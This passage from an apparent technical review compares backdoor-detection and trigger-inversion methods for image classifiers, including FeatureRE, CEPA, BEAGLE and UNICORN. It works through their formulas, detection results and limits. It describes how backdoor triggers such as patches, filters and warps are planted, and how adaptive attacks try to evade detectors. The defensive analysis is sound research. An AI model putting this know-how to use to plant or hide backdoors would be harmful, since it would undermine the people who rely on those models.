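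A fixed limit of 0.25 is hard to justify because activations have no natural scale. If someone made a₄ a hundred times larger and the next layer's weight on it a hundred times smaller, the classifier would behave exactly the same, but activations of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 would become 490, 500 and 510 and no longer meet the limit. The limit may suit conventionally trained networks, but an attacker who controls the weights can rescale them.

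### Success means a pattern pasted into the features

FeatureRE reports a backdoor when the attack success rate (ASR) exceeds 80%. It computes this rate by taking the activations of a clean picture, overwriting the masked activations with t, and passing the result to the head. The usual ASR of an inverted trigger would instead require running the generated picture F(x) through the whole network and checking the label. The training loss also uses the overwritten activations, so the search never requires the model to classify F(x) as the target.

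The pasted pattern t is still close to what each of the U-Net's pictures produces, because t is their average and the spread limit keeps each picture near it. But F(x) may also change the activations outside the mask, which the test replaces with the clean picture's. A generated picture could have the right pattern in the masked 5% of the layer and still get another label because of changes in the remaining 95%. The 80% test therefore shows that the pattern controls the head's output, but not how often an actual picture would activate the backdoor.

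A clean network can pass such a test too. If a few neurons carry most of the evidence for "aeroplane", pasting strong values into them may turn most pictures into aeroplanes. The U-Net makes this harder because it must produce those values with a small image change, but clean networks have such weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues therefore add a final check, from earlier work on comparing features, to separate implanted backdoors from patterns that fool a clean network. Their detection results depend on both the search and this check.

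### Detection results

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet18 models for each of four attacks, using ten clean pictures per class. The table gives the share of the 40 models that each method correctly classified as clean or backdoored. ABS and K-arm both look for a static pattern in the pixels.

| Attack | ABS | K-arm | FeatureRE | Backdoors FeatureRE found (of 20) |
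|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95% | 100% | 98% | 20 |
| Nashville filter | 83% | 50% | 93% | 18 |
| WaNet | 78% | 73% | 93% | 18 |
| IAD | 58% | 55% | 95% | 19 |

FeatureRE wrongly flagged one clean model in each row. It doesn't improve on K-arm for patches, where K-arm made no mistakes. Its largest gain is on IAD, where K-arm found 2 of the 20 backdoored models and ABS found 3. Detecting 18 of 20 models is compatible with a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%, so the differences between FeatureRE's rows could easily be due to chance. The gap between FeatureRE and the older methods on IAD is far too large to be due to chance.

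FeatureRE had similar results for WaNet on two other datasets, finding 9 of 10 backdoored models for handwritten digits and 8 of 10 for GTSRB, with one false alarm in total. It also did better than two detectors trained on collections of clean and backdoored models. One of these, ULP, found 1 of 20 WaNet models, while FeatureRE found 17.

The evidence for ISSBA, the attack that hides a string in faint noise, is more limited. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, FeatureRE detected four of five backdoored models and flagged none of five clean ones. The paper reports this as 90% accuracy, but one more miss would have lowered it to 80%.

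FeatureRE classified 90% of the models correctly for label-specific (all-to-all) backdoors, finding nine of the ten backdoored models, and 85% for the clean-label attack. The gap between these two attacks and others was wider on Wide-ResNet34, a larger network, with 224 by 224 pixel images, where FeatureRE found all five models with a patch backdoor and all five with IAD, but only three of five each for the clean-label and label-specific backdoors.

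Wang and colleagues suspect that the clean-label attack mixes benign and backdoor features. This is plausible because the attacker puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, so the network can use both kinds of features together. Their clean-label backdoors also worked less reliably, with an attack success rate of 86.94%. If they are right, the attack is a partial exception to the idea that a trigger's features are independent of everything else.

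### Choosing the limits, the layer and the number of pictures

On the IAD models, tightening the image limit to 0.05 lowered the number of backdoors found from 19 to 18 and removed the one false alarm. With the limit loosened to 0.35, the method found all 20 backdoors but flagged three clean models. Changing the spread limit or the mask size had similarly modest effects, and accuracy stayed at 90% or above for all of these settings. The number of clean pictures mattered more. Accuracy fell markedly with fewer than ten per class, probably because the U-Net overfits when it has so few, and hardly changed between ten and 100.

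Accuracy also depends on where the defender splits the network. Averaged over the four attacks, it was 86.5% for a split at the ninth convolutional layer, 89.5% at the thirteenth and 94.75% at the last. For IAD, it stayed at 85% up to the thirteenth layer, then rose to 90% at the fifteenth and 95% at the last.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that deeper layers disentangle features better, and that once the separation appears in one layer, it persists in all later ones. They argue that a network that never separated the two kinds of features would have low benign accuracy or a low ASR. They base this on earlier studies of convolutional networks and do not prove it. When they trained a backdoor to break the separation, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%, although the attack also lost some accuracy and ASR.

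### Repair by flipping neurons

The mask tells the defender which neurons to change as well as whether there is a backdoor. FeatureRE repairs the model by reversing the sign of every masked activation:

Flip(aᵢ) = −aᵢ if neuron i is in the mask, and aᵢ otherwise.

The repaired model is B(Flip(A(x))). It needs no retraining, because the flip is an extra step between the feature extractor and the head. In the four-neuron example, the flip changes a₄ from 5 to −5 on a triggered picture. The target's score drops from 10 to −10, and the model picks the class with the strongest ordinary evidence. On a clean picture with a₄ = 0.2, the target's score drops only from 0.4 to −0.4, so the label rarely changes.

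The flip works better than setting a₄ to zero when the mask misses some backdoor neurons, because a negative contribution can cancel what the missed neurons add. In the paper's tests, the flip reduced the average ASR to 0.26%. It can still fail if the mask is too small. A pattern can activate the backdoor without covering every neuron that can activate it, so a mask that is sufficient for detection may still leave the backdoor working.

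### A shared shift instead of shared values

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also look for something common in feature space, but they drop both the mask and the U-Net. Their method, CEPA, gives each picture x its own small pixel change δₓ and requires all these changes to move the activations by roughly the same amount μ. For each source class and candidate target t, it minimises the average over the clean pictures of

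−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ‖A(x + δₓ) − A(x) − μ‖²,

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to t, and A here ends at whichever inner layer the defender chooses. The first term pushes each picture towards the target label, and the second penalises disagreement about the shift. The method alternates between gradient steps on the pixel changes and setting μ to the average shift. It starts from no change at all and raises λ when more than 90% of the pictures have reached the target for several steps in a row, which tightens the agreement. It lowers λ when too few have.

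CEPA's fixed shift differs from FeatureRE's fixed values. Suppose a₄ is 0, 1 and 2 in three clean pictures. Under FeatureRE, all three should end at the same value, say 5, after shifts of 5, 4 and 3. Under CEPA, all three should shift by the same amount, say 5, and end at 5, 6 and 7. Those values have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so FeatureRE would reject them.

Each idea holds exactly for a different simple trigger in the first layer's weighted sums. The SIG wave adds the same amounts to every picture, so it shifts those sums by fixed amounts, unless pixel values are clipped at the limits of the brightness range. A patch overwrites pixels, so any neuron whose inputs all lie inside the patch has the same weighted sum for every picture. Neither idea has to hold exactly in deeper layers.

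CEPA raises an alarm for a label if the shift μ is unusually large or the disagreement is unusually small. It measures the disagreement as σ/‖μ‖, where σ is the typical distance of a picture's own shift from μ. For a label without a backdoor, the pixel changes are ordinary adversarial perturbations, small changes that fool the network on one picture at a time, and Li and colleagues see no reason for the resulting shifts to agree. The scale of the activations doesn't affect this ratio, since multiplying them all by 100 multiplies σ and ‖μ‖ equally.

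The experiment used one ResNet-18 model for each of four triggers on CIFAR-10, and one clean model. The chessboard trigger adds a pattern that changes brightness by only 2 levels out of 255. The numbers are anomaly indices, calculated as in Neural Cleanse, with 2 as the usual threshold.

| Layer and measure | Patch | WaNet | Chessboard | Blend | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, size of shift | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
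| 5, disagreement | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| 13, size of shift | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
| 13, disagreement | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

At layer 5, the method detected all four backdoors with either measure. The size of the shift gave a clearer signal than the disagreement for all four, though the two are related, because shifts in different directions would cancel out in the average. Li and colleagues suggest running the method on several layers and flagging a model if any index reaches 2. That rule would flag their own clean model, whose index at layer 13 was 2.02, but they call this borderline and count no false positives. One clean CIFAR-10 model is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

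CEPA checks its inverted triggers on real pictures, which FeatureRE's 80% test does not. For a new picture, the defender searches for the pixel change whose effect on the activations is closest to μ, without looking at the label. The model then classified 91.11% of new pictures as the target for the patch, 88.89% for the blend, 81.11% for WaNet and 93.33% for the chessboard. The real triggers had ASRs between 91.53% and 97.31%. So μ carries over to new pictures, but the defender has to run a separate search for each one instead of applying a single trigger function. For the patch, the largest pixel changes were in the patch's location, although they did not look much like the patch.

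Li and colleagues criticise FeatureRE for assuming an all-to-one backdoor and for the computation it would need if a defender had to train a network for every pair of classes. The first criticism doesn't fit, because FeatureRE's algorithm loops over pairs of classes and was tested on label-specific backdoors. CEPA took about two hours on a CIFAR-10 model and about 40 hours on a CIFAR-100 model, while FeatureRE took about nine minutes on CIFAR-10 and two and a half hours on the ImageNet subset. The computers differed, and some of FeatureRE's speed comes from the K-arm scheduler, but these times are not evidence that CEPA needs less computation.

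In one adaptive test, the attacker trained the network to make the trigger's shifts in the second-to-last layer vary as much as possible. The attacker had to poison half the training set and got an ASR of only 75%. CEPA still detected the backdoor at layer 5, with an index of 46.36. The attacker had not targeted that layer, so an attack on it would be a harder test.

### Measuring the shift with the trigger in hand

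An experimenter who knows the trigger can check directly whether the shift is the same from picture to picture. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) took 100 pictures with and without a trigger, averaged the difference in activations, and subtracted this average from the activations of other triggered pictures. If the shift is much the same for every picture, the network should return to the true label. The method needs triggered pictures, so it is not inversion. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) defines a similar average direction in another type of network, but does not present it as a defence because it also requires the trigger.

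The table shows accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 pictures after the subtraction at five points in a PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet18. Without the subtraction, accuracy was between 0.2% and 5.3%.

| Attack | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 91.8% |
| Blend | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% | 93.6% |
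| BppAttack | 0.7% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 84.3% | 66.6% | 91.0% |
| WaNet | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% | 91.2% |
| IAD | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% | 91.3% |

For every attack, subtracting one average at some point in the network restores most of the true labels. This is the best evidence for a fixed pattern in feature space, and it covers triggers that have no fixed pattern in the pixels. Across seven attacks and three combinations of dataset and network, accuracy at the best point in the network was within one percentage point of benign accuracy in 10 of 21 cases. The worst result was 84.1% for IAD on GTSRB, compared with a benign accuracy of 97.5%.

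It also shows that no single layer suits every trigger. The IAD shift becomes consistent only in the last block, which fits FeatureRE's lower accuracy on IAD when it split the network earlier. For the other attacks, Ahlers and colleagues suggest that the fall in the last block happens because late layers discard the content of the picture. Once the evidence for the true class is gone, removing the trigger's effect can't restore it, so the fall doesn't mean that the shift has become inconsistent. A layer that is good for detecting a backdoor can therefore be poor for undoing it.

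In the WaNet row, CEPA found a clear signal at layer 5, which is the end of the first block in the usual numbering of a ResNet-18. Yet subtracting the average shift at that point did nothing for WaNet. Training may explain the difference. Li and colleagues describe planting the warp by poisoning the data and do not mention noise mode. Without noise mode, their network may have learned the pixel traces that warping leaves, which an early layer can detect. If so, CEPA might do worse on a WaNet model trained with noise mode, as its inventors intended, and worse still on IAD, which was not among CEPA's four triggers.

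### Searching away from the class's own features

A search in feature space can also find the target class's ordinary features instead of the trigger's. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called CSO. CSO uses feature masks like FeatureRE's, but it has one for each class, and each mask describes its class rather than the trigger.

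For class k, the method chooses a mask v so that the head can recognise clean pictures of k from the activations inside the mask but not from the rest. It then adds a penalty to an existing search. The penalty is the average cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction) between the activations of a candidate triggered picture and the masked activations of clean pictures of the target class. Negative similarities count as zero, so moving away from the class adds no penalty.

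If the earlier example has a fifth neuron, a₅, that carries the ordinary evidence for the target class, the target's score becomes a₅ + 2a₄, while a clean class's score is a₁. An unrestricted search can raise a₁ as easily as a₄, so the clean class may look as suspicious as the target. If the search must keep a₁ and a₅ fixed, it cannot raise the clean class's score, but it can still raise the target's through a₄. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier whose weights for each clean class are a combination of that class's training examples. In a real network, classes share features, so the separation is only approximate.

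They tested the penalty under difficult conditions, with about the lowest share of poisoned data that still gave a working backdoor. They used ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models per attack, ran each search five times, and counted a detection only if it named the right target label. Adding the penalty to Neural Cleanse raised the detection rate from 26% to 54% for WaNet, from 44% to 74% for IAD and from 0% to 18% for BppAttack. Adding it to PT-RED, which searches for a small additive change, raised the rate from 46% to 62% for WaNet and from 4% to 12% for IAD, but made no difference for BppAttack.

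These gains are larger than the UNICORN experiments would suggest, since a constraint on inner activations barely helped Neural Cleanse with a filter there. Neural Cleanse still can't express a warp with the penalty, so the penalty probably helps by stopping the search from relying on the target class's own features, which are easier to exploit, so that it finds whatever simpler cue the network has learned. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged clean models about as often as before, in 28% of trials without the penalty and 30% with it.

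## The view that a trigger is a patch in a transformed input space

FeatureRE moves the mask and pattern from the picture into the network's activations. A defender can instead keep them in the input but first transform the picture into a different description. A filter changes every pixel, but it may change only one or two numbers in a description that lists overall brightness separately from shapes. A suitable description is hard to find without knowing the trigger. The first methods chose a family of transformations by hand or from captured attacks, while UNICORN learns the transformation during the search.

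### One learned layer for filters

ABS, by Liu and colleagues, varies one neuron's activation at a time while holding the rest of the layer fixed, and looks for neurons that raise one label's score far above the others on every available picture. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, it then searches for an input change that activates the neuron without changing the rest of its layer. For patches, this change consists of the usual mask and pattern. For filters, ABS learns the weights for combining the original picture with three smoothed versions of it, which hold the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around each position.

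This form can express some transformations that the patch formula can't. A weight of 1.5 on the pixel itself and −0.5 on the local average turns 0.4 into 0.35 and 0.6 into 0.65 wherever that average is 0.5, as the contrast filter discussed earlier does. But no choice of weights can reproduce a warp that copies each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, because the maximum, minimum and average of a small window stay the same when the window is flipped from left to right. Liu and colleagues claim only to handle transformations that one layer can describe.

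The tests used two Instagram filters: Nashville, which makes pictures yellowish and raises their contrast, and Gotham, which makes them black and white with a bluish tint. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the inverted triggers had an average ASR of 90% to 100%. The highest ASR in a clean model was 80%, on CIFAR-10, where some triggers looked like antlers and made the model classify other animals as deer. With one picture per label, a CIFAR-10 score is based on at most ten pictures, so the gap between 80% and 90% may come from a single picture.

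### Learning the family from captured attacks

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) considers what a defender can do after an attack is caught. It assumes the defender has ten triggered pictures and 100 clean pictures for each of a few backdoored models, along with the original and target labels. The defender uses these and a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic pictures, to build a scanner that looks for the same type of backdoor in other models, for which no triggered pictures are available.

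The first step splits each captured picture into a clean picture and a trigger. For patches and blends, BEAGLE rearranges the patch formula:

x = (x' − mt) / (1 − m).

If the mask m is 0.3, the pattern t is white (1) and the captured pixel is 0.58, the original pixel was (0.58 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.4. BEAGLE starts without m or t, so it estimates them in a cycle. It uses the current estimate of the trigger to recover a rough clean picture, uses the GAN to make that picture realistic, and then uses the realistic picture to improve the estimate. The model must give the recovered clean picture its original label, and the recovered trigger must also work on the other clean pictures.

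For warps and filters, BEAGLE uses a second formula, in which each new pixel value is a weighted sum of the 3 by 3 block around the old pixel, plus a constant:

x'(p) = Σ w(p, q) · x(p + q) + b(p),

where q runs over the nine positions in the block. The contrast filter needs a weight of 1.5 at the centre and a constant of −0.25. A warp that copies each pixel from its right needs a weight of 1 on the right-hand neighbour and 0 elsewhere, and a shift of half a pixel needs 0.5 on each of the two pixels. The patch formula could express neither the filter nor the warp.

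The formula is very flexible because its weights can differ at every position. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, each with nine weights and a constant, which makes 30,720 free parameters. BEAGLE therefore penalises large differences between the weights at nearby positions. The formula still cannot reproduce some triggers exactly. It treats the three colour channels separately, so it cannot mix them to make a black-and-white picture, as Gotham requires. However, the triggers that BEAGLE recovered for Gotham had an ASR of 100%, so this is another case in which an inexact copy was enough.

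BEAGLE then groups similar attacks and calculates the usual range of each coefficient. A scanner searches a new model as before, but with a penalty when a coefficient leaves that range. For example, the polygon patches in one set of TrojAI models had an average size of 1,317 pixels, and the scanner penalised masks outside the range of about 1,033 to 1,600. Neural Cleanse's own penalty always increases with mask size. With BEAGLE's penalties instead, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 21 of 552 clean TrojAI models rather than 85, but missed 16 of 92 backdoored models rather than 7.

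Cheng and colleagues compared several searches on sets of 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, so the baseline accuracy is again 50%. The table gives the share of models that each search classified correctly. A one-class patch moves pictures of only one class to the target label.

| Search | Patch, all classes | Patch, one class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
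| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS, patch search | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter search | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Captured triggers, reused directly | 60% | 55% | 83% | 80% | 58% |
| BEAGLE scanners | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

The filter search in ABS works for Nashville but does little better than chance for Toaster, another Instagram filter, so a hand-chosen family may not cover all filters. Reusing the captured triggers fails for WaNet because each backdoored model has its own warp. BEAGLE's scanners do well because they keep the general form of the attack and search for new coefficients in each model.

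The scanners depend heavily on being built from samples of the right type of attack. When Cheng and colleagues ran three of them on 20 WaNet models, the scanner built from WaNet samples detected 18, the one built from filters detected two and the one built from patches detected none. BEAGLE therefore gives a defender little help against a new type of trigger until someone captures examples of it.

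The flexible formula also finds working triggers in clean models. On CIFAR-10, adding BEAGLE to ABS raised detection accuracy for WaNet from 58% to 93%. The average ASR of the inverted trigger rose from 42% to 94% in backdoored models, but it also rose from 20% to 80% in clean ones. For the DFST sunset attack, the average reached 96% in backdoored models and 79% in clean ones. The scanner flagged a model when the ASR was at least 88%. This threshold still separated most of the backdoored models from the clean ones, but by a much narrower margin than one would expect from the detection accuracy. Cheng and colleagues attribute the high rates in clean models to adversarial perturbations, which a flexible formula can produce even when the model has no backdoor.

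### Choosing the coordinates during the search

Wang and colleagues, in the UNICORN paper, define a trigger as a mask and pattern in some other description of the picture. A function φ converts the picture into that description and φ⁻¹ converts it back:

x' = φ⁻¹( (1 − m)φ(x) + mt ).

If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula.

In an example with two-pixel pictures, φ maps each picture to its mean and its second pixel minus that mean. The picture (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.7, 0.1), and (0.4, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.2). In these coordinates, a trigger that sets the mean to 0.3 has the mask (1, 0) and a pattern whose first entry is 0.3. It changes the pictures to (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2), which convert back to the pixel values (0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5).

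The pixels fell by 0.4 in the first picture and by 0.3 in the second, although the trigger set the same coordinate to the same value in both. No single mask and pattern on the pixels could produce both changes, because the second pixel started at 0.8 in both pictures and ended at different values.

A defender does not know which φ the attacker's trigger calls for. UNICORN therefore trains two U-Nets of the same design, P to stand in for φ and Q to stand in for φ⁻¹:

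x' = Q( (1 − m)P(x) + mt ).

The search adjusts the mask, the pattern and both networks together. BEAGLE needs examples of an attack to choose a family of transformations, whereas UNICORN needs only the suspect model and some clean images, ten per class in these experiments.

### The limits on the search

Wang and colleagues place four limits on the solution. The first two concern the new coordinates:

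- **Inversion error.** Converting a clean picture with P and back with Q must nearly return the original, so ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ must be below 0.01. Otherwise Q could damage every picture, whether or not the mask changed anything.
- **Mask size.** The mask may cover at most 10% of the transformed space. In the pixels, a small mask means that most of the picture stays as it was. It has no such meaning here, since changing the mean alone altered both pixels in the example above.

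The third limit keeps the triggered picture similar to the original. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures in small windows and equals 1 when they are identical. If μ and μ' are the average brightnesses in a window, σ² and σ'² are the variances, and c is the covariance of the two sets of pixels, then

SSIM = [ 2μμ' / (μ² + μ'²) ] · [ 2c / (σ² + σ'²) ],

apart from two small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor falls when the brightness changes, and the second falls when the contrast or the arrangement of the pixels changes. UNICORN requires an SSIM above 0.85.

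This limit excludes some simple brightness changes. Changing the mean from 0.7 to 0.3, as in the two-pixel example, leaves the second factor at 1 but lowers the first to 0.42/0.58, or about 0.72, so UNICORN would reject that trigger. Changing the mean to 0.4 gives 0.86, which just passes. A trigger that halves the brightness of every pixel has an SSIM of about 0.64, so UNICORN's search cannot return it at full strength, even though its formula can express it.

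The limit assumes that attackers want triggered pictures to look normal. In the ABS paper, Liu and colleagues argue that a trigger need not be small, because nobody sees it until the attack begins, when hiding it may no longer matter much. The same argument applies to an obvious filter. UNICORN may still find a weaker version of the filter that activates the backdoor, depending on how exact the trigger has to be.

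The fourth limit is what Wang and colleagues call disentanglement. They assume, as in FeatureRE, that a small part of the activations carries the trigger's effect and that the target label follows whatever the rest contain. To test this, UNICORN takes a triggered picture x' and a different clean picture z, and combines their activations:

L( B( n·A(x') + (1 − n)·A(z) ), yₜ ) + ‖n‖.

Here n is a mask on the activations, limited by default to 10% of the layer, and A and B are the feature extractor and head from earlier. The loss must fall below 0.5. If we ignore the small term for the size of n, a cross-entropy of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the target label.

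The four-neuron network from the FeatureRE discussion shows what this rules out. Its target class scores 2a₄, and the other three classes score a₁, a₂ and a₃. If a clean picture has a₁ = 3 and a₄ = 0.2, a search could make the target win by reducing a₁, a₂ and a₃ to zero, because the target's score of 0.4 would then be the highest. Pasting a₄ = 0.2 into another clean picture that has a₂ = 3 would not make the target win, so the disentanglement limit rejects this solution. A trigger that raises a₄ to 5 gives the target a score of 10 in either picture. (As before, the example ignores the limit on mask size.)

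UNICORN pastes each triggered picture's own activations, whereas FeatureRE pastes an average over many pictures. UNICORN's loss also requires the model to classify the complete triggered picture as the target class, but FeatureRE's loss does not. UNICORN's reported attack success rate (ASR) therefore measures how often an actual picture activates the backdoor.

The full loss is

L( M(x'), yₜ ) + w₁‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ + w₂‖m‖ − w₃·SSIM(x', x) + w₄·L_dis,

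where L_dis is the disentanglement loss. Each weight is zero while the solution respects the corresponding limit, and switches to a fixed value when the solution breaks it. These values are 200 for w₁, 10 for w₂ and w₃, and 1 for w₄. For example, while the inversion error is above 0.01, reducing it by 0.001 lowers the loss by 0.2. Once the error is below 0.01, reducing it further gains nothing, and the search can concentrate on the target label and any limits it still breaks.

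### How well the inverted triggers worked

Wang and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using nine network designs. They measured the ASR of the inverted triggers on images the search had not used. It averaged 96.37% for pixel-space triggers (patch, blend and SIG), 96.55% for the three filters, 95.55% for WaNet and 93.92% for BppAttack. For WaNet on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 models, UNICORN reached 99.95%, while Neural Cleanse and its descendants reached at most 65%.

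Results varied more by network than these averages show. For WaNet, the ASR ranged from 84.45% on Wide-ResNet34 to 100% on DenseNet121. The lowest result in the comparison was 82.29%, for BppAttack on MobileNetV2.

UNICORN flags a model if the inverted trigger for any label has an attack success rate above 90%, whereas Neural Cleanse compares trigger sizes across labels. In tests on 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet18 models per attack, UNICORN detected 19 of the backdoored models for patches, 20 for the 1977 filter and 18 for WaNet. It wrongly flagged one clean model in each test, so its accuracy was 95%, 97.5% and 92.5%, respectively.

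ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was a favourable choice for this test, because UNICORN's inverted triggers had their highest average ASR there, about 98%. In the wider comparison, the ASR was below 90% for five of the 88 combinations of attack, network and dataset, so the detection rule would have missed those backdoors. Lowering the threshold would catch them but might flag more clean models. Wang and colleagues do not report the typical ASR in their clean models, which would show how far the threshold could be lowered. That figure would be useful because BEAGLE's average ASRs in clean models were about 80%.

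Wang and colleagues report that removing the disentanglement limit lowered the average ASR of the inverted triggers on EfficientNetB0 from 94.25% to 64.56%, although their eight separate results average 65.0%. Even for the ordinary patch, ASR fell from 98.95% to 68.08%.

Overfitting probably explains why the search does worse with one constraint fewer, even though every solution it could find before is still available. On CIFAR-10, the search trains two whole U-Nets on only 100 clean images, so it can learn changes that work on those images and fail on new ones. Disentanglement makes each trigger's activations work alongside the benign features of other images, which favours triggers that also work on new images. The ASR on the images used in the search would help test this explanation, but the paper reports only the ASR on unseen images.

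UNICORN seems to need both the transformation and the disentanglement limit, since neither alone came close to the full method. Adding disentanglement to Neural Cleanse barely helped it detect the 1977 filter, and the inverted triggers still had an ASR of only about 70%. For the same filter, UNICORN had an ASR of 63.20% without disentanglement and 92.42% with it. The Neural Cleanse test used a different network, so the comparison is only rough.

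Removing the SSIM limit made the triggered images hard to recognise. Wang and colleagues show this with examples but do not report how removing the limit affected the ASR.

### Almost any change is a patch somewhere

UNICORN's definition covers very different attacks, but it may be too broad. For example, no pixel patch can express the contrast filter x' = 1.5x − 0.25, but the filter becomes a faint patch if φ(x) = 1/(x − 0.5). This φ maps pixels of 0.6 and 0.4 to 10 and −10, or to 6.67 and −6.67 if the filter is applied first. The filter therefore multiplies the transformed values by two thirds, as the patch formula does when m is one third and t is zero. φ is undefined at exactly 0.5, but the filter does not change that value. The mask does exceed UNICORN's 10% limit, because its value is one third everywhere.

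Other coordinates can also avoid that limit. Suppose P sets aside one coordinate as a switch, which is 0 for every clean picture. Q returns the original picture when the switch is 0 and some other picture F(x) when it is 1. The mask then needs to cover only that coordinate, with a pattern of 1, and the inversion error is zero. F can be any function, including one that always returns a photograph of an aeroplane. The definition allows this because it requires only that applying P and then Q to a clean picture returns the original.

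If P and Q are flexible enough, the formula, the inversion limit and the mask limit together exclude nothing, so only the SSIM and disentanglement limits constrain the trigger. The SSIM limit excludes the aeroplane photograph but allows a faint adversarial perturbation that differs from picture to picture. The disentanglement limit excludes some of those perturbations, but it may still accept one that strongly activates the target class's ordinary features, because those features can also outweigh the evidence in another picture.

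Real U-Nets do not seem to learn such a switch easily. If they did, a tiny mask would be enough, yet shrinking the mask limit from 10% to 1% made the activations of the inverted triggers much less similar to those of the real ones. The design of the U-Nets, gradient descent and the test on unseen pictures all restrict the search in practice. The best evidence that they restrict it enough is that UNICORN flagged only one of 20 clean models, although that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 25%. The three tests may also add little to each other, because their identical false-alarm counts suggest that they used the same clean models.

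Some alarms in clean models may also point to real weaknesses. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme behind the TrojAI competition, describes models that learned false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker might exploit such a shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. A shortcut found by a flexible search is worth fixing, but finding it does not show that anyone attacked the model.

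It is also unclear how much the transformed mask and pattern add. One could test this by replacing P, Q, the mask and the pattern with a single U-Net that turns x directly into x', while keeping the SSIM and disentanglement limits. FeatureRE comes close to this design, with one U-Net, a limit on the image change and a mask on the activations. On CIFAR-10 ResNet18 models with patch, filter and WaNet backdoors, it detected 56 of 60 and UNICORN detected 57. Although the filters differed and FeatureRE used an extra check to reject patterns that fool clean networks, these results give little reason to think the second U-Net and the input mask improve detection.

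The patch attack provides a different kind of evidence for UNICORN. When the real trigger was a yellow square in the upper right corner, the inverted trigger was yellow and in the same place. The search could have encoded the patch in countless other ways, so it seems to tend to find simple solutions when they exist. For filters, warps and quantisation, the defender cannot check the coordinates this way. If one pair of networks works, another pair that reorders the same coordinates works equally well, so the defender cannot tell from P which space the attacker used.

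### Attacks that the tests left out

The eight attacks in the UNICORN paper do not include IAD or ISSBA, the two attacks in which a network generates a different pattern for each picture. The definition covers both, because Q could in principle contain the attacker's generator. But learning that generator from ten clean pictures per class would be much harder than learning a filter or a single warp, especially for IAD because of its cross-trigger training. FeatureRE detected most of the IAD and ISSBA backdoors in its tests, so a search with a U-Net can work against these attacks. Without results on them, however, the evidence for UNICORN's broader claim to handle triggers in any space is incomplete. All eight attacks also had a single target label, so label-specific backdoors remain untested.

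Wang and colleagues extended UNICORN to encoders, networks that turn pictures into features for other people's classifiers to use. An encoder has no labels of its own, so the search looks for a trigger that gives pictures features similar to those of one reference picture of the target class. In classifiers built on a backdoored encoder, the inverted triggers had an average ASR of 97.01%, compared with 97.87% for the real triggers. However, the real trigger was a white square, so inverting it did not require the transformed space.

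Some later work searches for triggers in pixel space again. *InverTune* (2025) describes a defence for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The defence searches for a mask and pattern in the picture and measures the result in CLIP's feature space. The paper claims that this method can reconstruct "even global transformations". For a warp, that can only mean finding a fixed pattern that activates the same backdoor.

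## The view that benign features should be separated first

FeatureRE and UNICORN both assume that the backdoor's effect fits a mask and pattern in the activations or in a transformed picture. A defender has no triggered pictures to check this assumption against. Xu and colleagues therefore start from clean pictures with correct labels, which the defender does have. Their method, BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features), finds the activations that the model needs to classify those pictures and treats the rest as suspect. It then looks for a change to the picture that affects only the suspect activations.

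### Finding the features that clean pictures need

The first step puts a mask m on the activations A(x). Each mask value lies between 0 and 1, and a high value marks an activation as benign. (FeatureRE's mask works the other way round and marks the backdoor.) The search solves

minimise over m:  L( B(m·A(x)), y ) − L( B((1 − m)·A(x)), y ),

summed over clean pictures x with true labels y. The first term is low when the head classifies the pictures correctly from the kept activations. The second has a minus sign, so the search also tries to make the head fail when it receives only the remainder.

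The small example network from the discussion of feature space illustrates this. Three classes score a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the target class scores a₅ + 2a₄, where a₄ carries the backdoor. Suppose a clean picture of the first class has a₁ = 3, a₄ = 0.2 and zeros elsewhere. With a mask that keeps everything except a₄, the head outputs scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0 and picks the right class. With the remainder, it outputs 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 and picks the target label. The two losses are 0.14 and 1.50, so the total is 0.14 − 1.50 = −1.36.

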